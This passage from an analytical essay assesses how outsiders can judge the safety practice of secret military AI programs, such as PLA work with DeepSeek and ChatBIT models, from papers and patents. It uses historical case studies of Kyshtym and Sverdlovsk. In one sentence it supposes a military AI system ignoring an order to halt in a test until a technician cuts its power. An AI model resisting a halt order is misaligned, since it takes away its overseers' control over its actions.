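Other passages are easier to believe. The paper reports that the field tests showed a need for better wind resistance and positioning, and for training data that includes Chinese dialects. Someone inventing a trial would be less likely to think of dialects. A fair reading is that a PLA-linked team probably flew a few drones in a small exercise, but that the paper is poor evidence of how well language models made the decisions.

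A test can also measure the wrong thing. Cheung describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences built on an earlier Llama model to answer military questions. They offered sample answers and scored the model with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. An answer that drops a "not" can still score well on these measures. Yet by Cheung's account, the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for operational support.

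### What candour is worth

Cheung and Lau report that defence institutes evaluating DeepSeek models in 2025 noted fluctuating delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support statistical confidence. The report of small samples makes it more likely that somebody tests DeepSeek for military use, but less likely that the tests are good enough to rely on.

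How much more likely depends on whose tests these were. Cheung and Lau's note cites two articles. One, in *Aero Weaponry*, has a title that begins "Prospects for Unmanned Combat Systems". The other, in *Aerospace Technology*, is about drones and large models, and Cheung and Lau also cite it for DeepSeek's advantages in speed and size. Both sound like surveys of a field. If they are, the small samples may come from other people's experiments, including civilian or foreign ones, and the complaint would be weak evidence about any PLA laboratory. The articles' methods sections and footnotes would show whose tests they were.

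The original papers are also worth reading because English summaries may confuse technical details. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The "more compact" V3 reportedly suits these platforms better but sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. However, DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters. The experts may have meant smaller models derived from R1, or somebody between the laboratory and the English summary may have mixed the models up. Outsiders judging safety want to know about failures like over-aggressive targeting, so it matters whether anyone observed it in a trial.

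Secondary accounts can leave opposite impressions of the same work. Recorded Future describes a 2024 paper in which Academy of Military Sciences researchers adapted the same Llama model for military open-source intelligence. The firm reports that the researchers consider current language models prone to serious "hallucination" (confident invention) and unsuitable for direct use in that work. This appears to be the ChatBIT paper, though the two accounts date it three months apart. The researchers seem overconfident in Cheung's account and wary in Recorded Future's. The warning and the boast are consistent if the warning was about general models and the boast was about the researchers' own. Researchers often include such warnings in an introduction to explain why their product is needed, and would do so whether or not they test carefully.

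A general remark that AI can be unreliable is very weak evidence of safety practice. A description of a specific fault and the conditions that produced it is stronger evidence, because somebody probably had to run a trial to find it. A later paper in which the same group fixes the fault and repeats the test is stronger still. Even then, the evidence covers only the laboratory, and a unit in the field may have received the system before the repair.

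### When papers stop appearing

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build a bomb.

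Flyorov could draw that conclusion because he knew what the journals ought to have contained. Fission had been an active research subject since its discovery at the end of 1938. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, describes how physicists tried to agree on a voluntary halt to publication in the spring of 1939. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and papers continued to appear for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals, mainly because of fission. Without such controls, papers on fission would almost certainly have kept appearing, so their absence was strong evidence of secrecy.

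The absence of papers was weaker evidence of a bomb. The physicists began their censorship about two years before the US Army took over the bomb project, so a reader who inferred a weapons factory in the summer of 1940 would have been too early. The Soviet government also did not depend on Flyorov. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Flyorov's inference looks impressive today partly because other evidence confirmed it.

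The lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery, the spontaneous fission of uranium, is much harder to interpret. According to a claim relayed by JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog and not a strong source, this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was developing the bomb. But the blog also points out that Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, which was reason enough for Americans not to reply.

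The empty journals gave no information about how careful the American bomb project was. The project had health staff who set limits on radiation exposure. It also had physicists who brought pieces of plutonium assemblies together by hand, and two of them died after accidents in 1945 and 1946. Flyorov would have seen the same gap in the journals if the project had employed no health staff, or if it had forbidden that kind of work. When a careful secret program and a careless one are equally likely to publish nothing, the likelihood ratio of that silence as evidence of care is 1.

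For AI, the first question is whether such papers were ever published. If a PLA institute has never published test reports, an analyst learns nothing from their absence this year. If it used to publish them and stopped, the reason may be secrecy, but there are several innocent explanations. The researchers may have moved to a company that doesn't publish, or lost their funding. They may now describe the same work under a fashionable new label, such as "embodied intelligence". Foreign journals may have become reluctant to deal with universities under sanctions. Good safety work can also go unpublished because few editors want an article about a system passing a standard test.

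Tracking what the authors publish next helps to distinguish these explanations. If they keep publishing on related subjects, the missing subject has probably become sensitive or lost its funding. If they vanish from every journal, they have more likely changed jobs, and when many researchers from different disciplines vanish at once, a large project may have recruited them. Soviet physicists reportedly noticed a similar pattern in 1940, when the names of prominent American scientists disappeared from the journals.

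Readers can learn more from small omissions than from complete silence. Soviet ecologists published measurements of contaminated wildlife after the 1957 nuclear waste explosion near Kyshtym but left out the cause, which gave foreign readers data to investigate. An analyst can also compare a conference paper with its later journal version and ask why a paragraph on failures was removed. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that people who notice an attempt to hide something pay more attention to it. Its example is a sentence about a fault that nearly kept America's Hanford reactors from operating.

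### The atomic agency and the Chinese database

Scher writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) systematically collects and analyses open literature, including scientific papers, to help check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He thinks the practice "can cleanly adapt to monitoring public AI research".

The same way of collecting papers would work well enough for AI, but the agency can also compare papers with the declarations that states must make about their nuclear material and activities. If scientists publish experiments on a process that their government has not declared, the agency can ask for an explanation and, where its agreement with the state allows, send inspectors. A paper therefore seldom has to prove anything alone. A secret AI program has declared nothing, and an outside analyst has no right to demand an explanation. The nearest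 substitute is to compare papers with other public records, for example by checking whether an institute that reports field trials has ever advertised for a test range. A single paper may also be enough to expose the banned research that Scher wants to find, but showing that a program is careful takes evidence of what it does repeatedly.

Analysts are also limited by which papers they can access. Much Chinese research is available mainly through CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), a commercial database of journals, theses and conference papers. In March 2023 CNKI told foreign universities that from April it would suspend their access to several collections, including theses and conference proceedings, citing Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Theses are useful for studying safety practice because a two-hundred-page thesis has more room to describe failed runs than a ten-page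 journal article. Conference papers matter too, and two of the papers behind Cheung and Lau's account of DeepSeek come from the 2025 China Command and Control Conference. Since the two researchers could still cite them, the suspension evidently hasn't blocked all access.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search with full access would find traces of testing for 60% of the programs that test, but half of those traces are in collections a foreign reader can't open. The foreign reader's chance of detecting testing is then 30%. If a program that doesn't test has a 5% chance of producing a misleading find, an empty search lowers a 50% estimate that a program tests to 42%, compared with 30% under full access. Gaps in access can also distort a chart of papers by year. A fall after 2023 may only reflect a lost library subscription, so the analyst should count the same journals, through the same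 access, in every year before attributing the fall to secrecy.

### What patents can and cannot prove

The *Drones* paper was published without its source code because of a pending patent application. Outsiders may learn less from the patent than they hope. Chinese law, like patent law in most countries, requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, but the applicant doesn't have to have built, tested or sold it. Examiners assess whether an invention is new, inventive and capable of use, not whether it is safe.

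Reuters made the same reservation about the filings it reviewed, and could not establish whether all the products existed. One filing, the Taipei Times reported, came from Beihang University and described using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms against small, low-flying targets. Recorded Future found a December 2024 filing in which a state-owned defence institute proposed to train a military language model on material from spies, intercepts, satellites and other sources, to support every phase of intelligence work. The proposal does not show that the model was built. Recorded Future did not check the technical claims in its sources, and it warns that organizations that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

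A patent might describe an officer confirming each target before a drone attacks. This shows that the applicants thought of the step and found it worth including, but a careless program could file the same text. It is also possible that a careful program uses a confirmation step but never patents it because the idea is old.

Patent counts have further problems. For years Chinese local governments paid people to file patents, and patents still help people win promotions and help technology companies qualify for a lower tax rate. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing applications by the end of June and to end other patent subsidies by 2025. A drop in filings after that could therefore reflect the loss of subsidies, with no change in research. China also handles defence inventions that it considers secret through a separate system, so a military institute's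 public patents cover only inventions that somebody judged safe to publish.

Publication delays also distort the count. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, unless the applicant asks for it sooner. By October 2025, Reuters had seen filings from that June, so those applicants had presumably asked for early publication. Others from the same month may not appear until the end of 2026. In two years of filings, Reuters found 35 from NUDT and a group of military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 on AI that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. These filings are useful evidence about the hardware in the laboratories, but they don't show when the chips reached China or what happened when the systems failed.

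Patents can still offer modest help in judging safety, because applicants usually begin by describing what is wrong with existing systems to show why theirs is an improvement. If an engineer writes in an application that current drone controllers behave unpredictably after losing their radio link, the analyst has a named, dated source for a safety problem. The applicant has a reason to overstate the problem, so the analyst should treat the claim as a lead and search for the inventors' papers, which are more likely to describe any trials.

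## A test case: how outsiders reconstructed the 1957 Soviet nuclear waste explosion

Analysts who study a secret program's papers seldom learn whether they read them correctly. One Cold War case is an exception. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a closed complex in the southern Urals where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its bombs. The Soviet government did not admit the accident, usually named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, until 1989. In the 1970s and early 1980s, outsiders with no access to the plant tried to work out what had happened, largely from Soviet scientific journals, and reached very different answers.

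### A claim that officials doubted

In a November 1976 *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists, Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in England, wrote that buried nuclear waste had erupted in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. He put the site near Blagoveshchensk, about 300 kilometres west of the Mayak plant. CIA analysts looked for a waste burial site near that town and found none, and in February 1977 an official at the US Energy Research and Development Administration wrote that it knew of no Soviet atomic installations there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes both documents. A search that far from the plant had almost no chance of finding the burial site, so the failure to find one was no evidence against the accident.

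American regulators later visited the Soviet Union and showed their hosts a newspaper story about the explosion. The hosts said they knew of no such incidents, but they would probably have said that whether or not the explosion had happened.

In January 1978 Dale Myers, the US Under Secretary of Energy, told a congressional committee chairman that his department could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. He admitted that the department had no concrete information on Soviet waste practices in the late 1950s, but assumed they were generally similar to American ones. William Stratton and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 1979 that cooling for a waste tank "could be made highly reliable", as quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, a later essay on the case. They suggested that any contamination came from weapons tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles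 to the north. They also doubted that only one person would have discussed an accident of that size in over 20 years.

Stratton's group was probably right that Soviet engineers knew how to cool a waste tank. But as the essay points out, the group also assumed that Soviet managers would make sure the tanks were kept cool.

### From deer and lakes to an accident

Medvedev responded to the disbelief by reading Soviet research in radioecology, the study of how radioactive substances move through soil, water, plants and animals. Scientists at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory then repeated his search. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, explained the reasoning to American regulators in May 1979. The transcript is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979).

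By then his team had found at least 115 articles, published in many journals over about ten years. They described wildlife living with large amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that collects in bone. The articles described the contamination as experimental or as a single treatment, without further explanation. Medvedev and the Oak Ridge team asked whether anyone would have planned such an experiment.

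The contaminated deer made a deliberate experiment unlikely. The Soviet scientists had collected 21 of them, and deer range widely. If the forest held two deer per square kilometre and the scientists shot a tenth of them (both figures are invented for illustration), 21 deer would imply about 105 square kilometres of contaminated forest. Even if they shot half the deer, the area would be about 21 square kilometres, far larger than a test plot needs to be. The papers also described contaminated lakes of up to about 20 square kilometres. On land, the strontium reached 3.4 millicuries per square metre (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second), which Auerbach considered too high for a deliberate experiment.

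Another clue was a shortage of caesium-137. Fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in similar amounts, and each loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, so the ratio between them stays near one for decades. In the Soviet land studies, strontium exceeded caesium by more than 100 to 1. A bomb or a burning reactor would have scattered both. Auerbach could think of only two explanations: workers had extracted the caesium on purpose, perhaps for irradiating food, or it had boiled off in a hot stage of processing. Either way, the material had been through a chemical plant before it escaped. The ratio was also strong evidence against Stratton's theory that the contamination was fallout from weapons tests.

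The ratio of cerium-144 to strontium-90 showed how old the waste was when it escaped, because cerium-144 loses half its radioactivity in 285 days while strontium-90 takes about 29 years. In fresh fission products, cerium is roughly 35 times as radioactive as strontium. The ratio falls to about 15 after one year and about 6 after two, and after ten years the cerium is almost gone. In one study of contaminated water, cerium was the main source of radioactivity at the start, so Auerbach concluded that the waste was one to two years old when it escaped. That ruled out Medvedev's idea that waste buried for many years had erupted. Russian figures published later give a ratio of about 12, which corresponds to a little over a year.

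The species lists in the articles revealed the location. Only one article named Chelyabinsk Province, but all of them listed trees, animals and soils, and some described the lakes. The Oak Ridge scientists compared these lists with Soviet works on natural history and found that only one part of the country had the whole combination. To hide the location, censors would have had to remove the species as well as the place names, which would have left little ecology to publish.

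Medvedev made one very large mistake. Using a paper on a single contaminated lake, he estimated that the lake held a billion curies of strontium-90, assuming that it had no outlet and that all the strontium in the surrounding land had drained into it. Auerbach's team found that the lake did have an outlet, and that strontium would not have moved out of the soil so completely even in ten years. They put the figure at 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies. A billion curies was also more than the waste tanks at Hanford, America's main plutonium complex, held after decades of production. The Soviet Union had too few reactors in 1957 to have made that much, so anyone who checked reactor capacity could have rejected Medvedev's figure without knowing anything about the lake.

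### The Oak Ridge answer

*Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) drew on more than 150 Soviet articles, along with émigrés' accounts and released CIA files. Their shorter version in *Science*, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), dated the accident to the winter of 1957–58 and estimated that the contaminated zone held 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quoted their judgement that the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from plutonium production.

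The isotopes showed that the material was young waste from a chemical plant, but none of this evidence showed that a tank had exploded. Scientists used their knowledge of American plants to work out how such waste might explode. In 1979 Auerbach still listed several possibilities, including an accidental chain reaction, a hydrogen explosion and an explosion of ammonium nitrate. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) reports that the *Science* paper proposed that a cooling or other safety system had failed, the waste had overheated, and either its nitrogen compounds had then reacted with organic material such as acetates, or ammonium nitrate had detonated. The version involving organic material is very close to what happened.

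### Why Los Alamos rejected a waste accident

In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), Soran and Stillman accepted that land east of Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed many years of Soviet carelessness, not a waste accident. Both worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and Stillman had also signed Stratton's critique. They argued that leaking reactors had released radioactive cooling water into the Techa, a river with about a thousandth of the flow of the Columbia at Hanford, and that yellowish smoke from a chemical plant had caused acid rain that killed vegetation. They thought the Soviets might also have poured liquid waste into a dry lake bed, from which the wind could blow radioactive dust.

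Much of this was right. Thomas Rabl's 2012 account for the Environment & Society Portal reports that the plant dumped waste into the river from 1949 to 1952, that radiation sickness broke out in villages downstream, and that 17,245 workers received excessive doses between 1948 and 1958. Mayak did pour waste into an open lake, and in 1967 the wind carried radioactive dust from its drying shore. The two authors understood the plant's practices better than Myers or Stratton had, but they were wrong to use those practices as an argument against an explosion.

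The main error was to treat carelessness and a waste accident as competing explanations for the contamination. A grid of hypotheses works only if they exclude one another, but a careless plant is more likely than a careful one to have a waste accident. Each sign of bad practice should therefore have made an explosion more plausible. The analysis instead treated it as a reason to think the contamination could be explained without one.

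They also rejected an extreme version of the claim, a nuclear detonation in buried waste. Yet a few pages earlier they had described how ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent might explode in a drying waste pond and scatter radioactivity over a vast area. They noted that this would be a chemical explosion involving nuclear waste. This scenario is much closer to the real event than their conclusion, which was only that waste practices may have spread contamination.

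Soran and Stillman used Hanford inconsistently. They argued that the Soviets had copied American designs, and relied on this for the reactors and the chemical plant. Hanford kept its high-level waste in underground steel tanks, so the same argument would have led them to tanks at Mayak, which did have them. Instead, they decided that the Soviets, under pressure from Stalin, might have used open ground. By assuming a pond, they missed the tank explosion, as Myers had when he assumed modern steel tanks and concluded that waste could not explode.

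Some of the evidence fitted their explanation badly. They expected strontium and caesium to collect together at the bottom of the drying pond, so dust from it should have contained both, but they did not discuss why the caesium was missing. For the dust, they relied on a former resident's story of red powder that killed leaves, and of hospital patients with peeling skin after an explosion in April 1960, which was two and a half years too late to be the accident they were investigating. Lev Tumerman, a scientist who later emigrated to Israel, had driven through the area in about 1960 and seen a sign telling drivers not to stop for 20 or 30 kilometres and to go at maximum speed. Acid rain would not explain such a sign, and neither would a small river, which crosses a road at only one point. *Russian Kyshtym incident*, a 1982 note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, also rejected the acid-rain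 explanation.

The US Department of Energy had asked for the study, which described the allegations as bearing heavily on American decisions about nuclear waste. Sponsorship alone does not explain the study's conclusion, because scientists at Oak Ridge, which also worked for the department, reached the opposite one.

### The patients who did not appear in the journals

If hundreds of people had died, Soviet doctors would have treated many others. For *Search of the Russian scientific literature* (1983), researchers at Vanderbilt University read Soviet medical publications and underground writings and interviewed people who might know something. The radiation cases they found looked like ordinary overdoses from work or medical treatment, with no sign of mass irradiation. They concluded that the data were evidently secret.

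The researchers were partly right about secrecy. Soviet doctors had been examining the exposed population since 1957, and their results stayed out of public view for decades. But the researchers had started from the reports of mass casualties and used secrecy to explain why they found no sign of them. Another explanation was that the mass casualties had not occurred, and the empty search was only weak evidence for that. Suppose that, if they had occurred, there was a one-in-ten chance that censors would have let a revealing article through, and that no article would have wrongly suggested mass casualties. Finding nothing would then lower a 50% belief in mass casualties only to 47%.

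Later accounts support the alternative. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency says the explosion caused no immediate casualties. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* cites Russian reports of a maximum exposure of 52 rem, about half the dose at which radiation sickness usually begins. Harm that takes decades to appear is harder to count. A study quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* followed about 21,400 exposed people and attributed 27 of their 1,426 solid cancers to the accident. A search of medical journals in 1983 could not have found an effect that small.

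### What the CIA already had

Before Medvedev wrote about the explosion, the CIA had several reports of an accident. In May 1958 it recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had spoken of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk Province that spring. A March 1959 report described an accident in the winter of 1957 at a plant near Kasli, a town close to Kyshtym. According to the report, food shops in Kamensk-Uralsky had closed, and new supplies had come by train and truck. The city lies north-east of Mayak, the direction the wind carried the fallout. A February 1961 report mentioned burned villages, contaminated land and an explosion in March 1958 that wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant. The informant could not say whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

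The CIA said its sources in Brussels had spoken "independently but consistently". They all dated the explosion to spring 1958, about half a year too late. People who remember an event separately seldom all misdate it in the same way, so the people in Brussels were more likely repeating one rumour. An analyst who counted each of them as a separate witness would have been too sure of the date and of the word "atomic".

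Rabl writes that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture, and that the agency kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The reports the CIA released in 1977 show that it had good reason to believe there had been an accident and that an area was contaminated, but they give different dates and do not establish the cause. The agency withheld 15 other documents, so it may have known more. The released reports are enough to refute Stratton's argument that only one person had talked. They had been public for about two years when his critique appeared.

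### Marking the answers

Soviet authorities began to describe the accident in the summer of 1989. That November, Buldakov, Demin and colleagues presented Soviet health findings at a conference in Vienna (*Medical Consequences of the Radiation Accident in the Southern Urals in 1957*, 1990). The table compares these and later disclosures with what outsiders had concluded.

| | Medvedev | Trabalka and colleagues | Soran and Stillman | Disclosed from 1989 |
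|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1957–58 | Winter of 1957–58 | Gradual, from the late 1940s | 29 September 1957 |
| Cause | Eruption of buried waste | Probably a chemical explosion of waste | River dumping, smoke, perhaps a waste pond | Chemical explosion in an uncooled waste tank |
| Strontium-90 | A billion curies in one lake | 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies | No estimate | About 54,000 curies downwind |
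| Area | Over 2,600 sq km | At least 25–100 sq km badly contaminated, perhaps over 1,000 in all | No overall estimate | 15,000–20,000 sq km lightly contaminated, about 560 more heavily |
| Deaths | Hundreds | Repeated émigrés' reports of hundreds | Treated as rumour | No immediate casualties |

Oak Ridge did best, though it was less exact than the range for strontium suggests. According to Johnston's Archive, about 54,000 curies of strontium-90 fell downwind. The lower end of the estimate was nearly twice that amount, and the upper end about 18 times. But about nine-tenths of the total radioactivity landed beside the tank. If that material had the same composition as the fallout, the explosion threw out about 540,000 curies of strontium-90, which is well inside the range. Auerbach had estimated at least 100,000 curies in a single lake, more than seems to have fallen across the entire downwind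 area. Either his figure was too high or the plant had also dumped waste there, a possibility he raised himself.

The areas are hard to compare because each depends on the minimum level of contamination counted. The disclosed figure of 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometres, from Kabakchi and colleagues, includes everything above 0.1 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre, about twice the level left by weapons tests. A threshold of 2 curies gives about 560 square kilometres. Medvedev's figure lies between the two, but he gave no comparable threshold, so he deserves little credit for it.

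### What nobody could read about the plant

According to Kabakchi and colleagues, the heat exchanger in the tank that exploded developed a fault in 1956, and staff shut it down. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and for over a year nobody tried to restore the cooling. The water slowly evaporated and left dry nitrates and acetates, which a spark from a faulty instrument set off. Rabl instead writes that the cooling failed and nobody noticed.

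These accounts describe different faults in safety practice. If nobody noticed that the cooling had stopped, the plant lacked working instruments or people to read them. If staff shut off the cooling knowingly, the plant lacked anyone who could check a colleague's calculation or insist on a repair. The deer would have contained the same strontium either way, and even with the disclosures, outsiders can't be sure which account is right.

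Whether an uncooled tank would explode also depended on the proportions of the salts in it, which only the plant's chemists knew. Kabakchi and colleagues heated small samples of the two salts mixed together and calculated that 30 tonnes of a mixture with 10% or 19% acetate would explode with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT. A mixture with about 4% acetate did not react.

The Soviet literature occasionally described routine practice. The Oak Ridge scientists found an account of a field test in which workers had dammed a three-kilometre gully and discharged waste into it for years before anyone discovered leaks. They also found that Soviet planners had seriously considered storing high-level waste in open earthen reservoirs to save money. People who had lived nearby provided stronger evidence about everyday care, reporting that the Techa was already highly radioactive by 1954.

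An accident is some evidence of carelessness. If, again using invented figures, a careless plant has a 20% chance of such an accident in ten years and a careful one has 5%, the likelihood ratio is 4, so an accident would raise a 50% probability of carelessness to 80%. But the accident does not show whether the maintenance, the monitoring or the arithmetic was bad. An analyst comparing the Soviet and British programs would also have needed other evidence, because eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a British plutonium reactor at Windscale caught fire and contaminated farmland.

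The Soviet ecologists could publish because the contamination had spread beyond the fence, where scientists from outside the plant could measure it. If a secret military AI system damaged civilian computer networks, outside researchers could likewise examine the damage and might work out roughly what kind of system had caused it. If the same system ignored an order to halt during a closed test, and a technician stopped it by cutting the power, outside researchers would probably find no evidence of it.

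## A second test case: the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

Anthrax broke out in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet doctors published a false account of the cause and left out the measurements, and outsiders needed more than a decade to disprove it. After the explosion at Mayak, by contrast, Soviet ecologists had published measurements but not the cause.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat, or breathing in spores, the dormant form in which the bacterium can survive in soil for many years. Skin infections usually heal, but infections from eating infected meat or breathing in spores are usually fatal without treatment.

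### A leak or bad meat

In January 1980 *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, printed an anonymous report from Sverdlovsk. It described an explosion at a military facility, a cloud of bacteria, and roughly a thousand deaths. In March the American embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation, and the ministry replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in violation of veterinary rules. The US government rejected this and maintained that spores had escaped from a biological weapons plant. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both countries had joined, banned such plants.

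Soviet publications then supported the ministry. In May two Moscow physicians, Bezdenezhnykh and Nikiforov, wrote in a medical journal that contaminated animal feed and privately sold meat had caused the outbreak. They gave no number of patients and didn't mention any deaths, according to Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). A legal magazine described the trial of two people who had sold the meat, and a veterinary journal covered the sick livestock. The government that had to answer the American question controlled all three publications, so an analyst should have counted them as one source.

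### Why the meat account was persuasive

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had advised the US government group that investigated the outbreak in 1980. He came to doubt the American case, most of which was classified. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, writes that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk added to his doubts by reporting that nothing extraordinary had happened there in April 1979.

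The professor's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both governments agreed that anthrax had killed people in the city, and one district alone had printed 20,000 warning leaflets. Someone who missed all this could also have missed the aftermath of a leak, so the report was about equally likely whether or not a leak had occurred.

In 1986 Meselson met four of the Soviet physicians in Moscow, and in 1988 a Soviet delegation presented the case to more than 200 American specialists. They now reported 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin cases, none fatal. They attributed the outbreak to 29 tons of bone meal from a plant at Aramil, near the city, where workers had kept no record of sterilization times and had moved raw and sterilized material in the same wheelbarrows. Farmers fed the bone meal to their animals, they said, and some sold the meat when the animals fell sick.

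The account also offered explanations for awkward facts. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, and the physicians said the factory had put meat from an infected carcass on sale on 8 April. Only one child had fallen ill, supposedly because families saved scarce meat for the adults who did the heaviest work. Nikiforov showed colour photographs of bleeding lesions in victims' intestines.

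Meselson correctly judged all this plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. In 1927, for example, 27 people in Yaroslavl died of what doctors diagnosed as intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage. Meselson called for a review of the American interpretation, but also wanted full autopsy and case data from the Soviets.

A detailed story usually deserves more belief than a vague one because more of its claims could be found false, but only if somebody can check them. In 1988 no outsider could visit Aramil or interview the families, and every detail came from physicians who had worked on the official response. One of them, Deputy Health Minister Burgasov, had directed it. When asked what the military facility in the city was for, he referred the question to the Defence Ministry.

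### What the preserved tissue showed

The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but organs and tissue preserved from 42 victims survived. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the autopsies. In June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson brought a team to the city. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims in 1979 and sat with the Soviet physicians at the 1986 meeting. She and David Walker, an American pathologist, re-examined the tissue with Abramova and Grinberg.

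Inhaled anthrax spores travel from the lungs to the lymph nodes in the chest. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reports bleeding and dead tissue in those nodes in all 42 bodies. Only 9 had diseased lymph nodes around the intestines, where an infection from meat would be expected to start. Eleven had a damaged spot in the lung where the bacteria had apparently entered.

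Nikiforov's photographs were probably genuine, since 39 of the 42 bodies had bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines. The bacteria had reached these organs through the blood. If such lesions occur in every victim of infected meat and in 93% of people who inhale spores, a photograph of one is only about 1.08 times as likely under the meat account as under the inhalation account. The photographs therefore gave almost no support to the meat account, although they looked like proof of it.

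The pathologists acknowledged that nobody had studied the bodies of people known to have caught anthrax by eating, as Meselson (1993) noted in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. If eating spores also destroyed the lymph nodes in the chest, all 42 bodies would show that damage. The autopsies were therefore not 42 independent tests of the meat account, and closing the gap required another kind of evidence.

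### Where the victims were on 2 April

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. They worked from gravestones, the pathologists' notes, hospital lists, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to pay compensation.

They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of the 66 had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19, the military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, bringing the total to 60.

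Five patients who lived and worked outside the area helped the team date the release. They had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the spores must have escaped between those dates. Records from the city's airport show that in that time the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from about 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports.

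Beyond the city, the line continued through six villages where livestock died of anthrax. Two sheep died on 5 April in the farthest, Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the compound. The ceramics factory, the base and the villages all lie along the path of the wind on one particular day. Infected meat can't explain that, though it could explain the cluster at the factory, and perhaps the reservists' cases if they ate at the base.

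Some facts fit the leak explanation less well. One document recorded the forced slaughter of a sheep on 28 March, before the leak would have happened. But the earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April, and anthrax had occurred naturally in the region since before the 1917 revolution, so one early case would not show that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. No patient in the team's data was younger than 24. The team could not explain this, although older people may be more susceptible.

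A Russian official objected that a leak should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. The team replied that a cloud widens as it travels, exposing more people to a lower concentration of spores. They calculated that between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, the dose along the cloud's centre fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4.

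*Possev*'s anonymous source was right about the place, the week and the cloud of bacteria, but gave a death toll about 15 times too high. The evidence found since can be explained without an explosion. Some later estimates of the deaths are higher than the team's count. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an analysis that suggested about 100.

### What the bacterium's genes added

*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports the bacterium's genome, reconstructed from the tissue of two victims. The strain was natural and ordinary, with no sign of engineering or of selection for drug resistance. This does not help decide between the two original accounts, because sick sheep would carry a natural strain and a weapons plant could have used a virulent natural strain without modifying it.

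The genome did count against a newer denial. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and a co-author, 2001) blamed the outbreak on sabotage with anthrax strains from South Africa and North America. The strain in the two victims is closely related to a Russian vaccine strain, and most of the wild relatives in its group come from Eastern Europe. Other victims may have had other strains, because an earlier study had found signs of more than one strain in other bodies. Multiple strains could have come from a plant that mixed them or from bone meal made from many carcasses.

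### The missing filter

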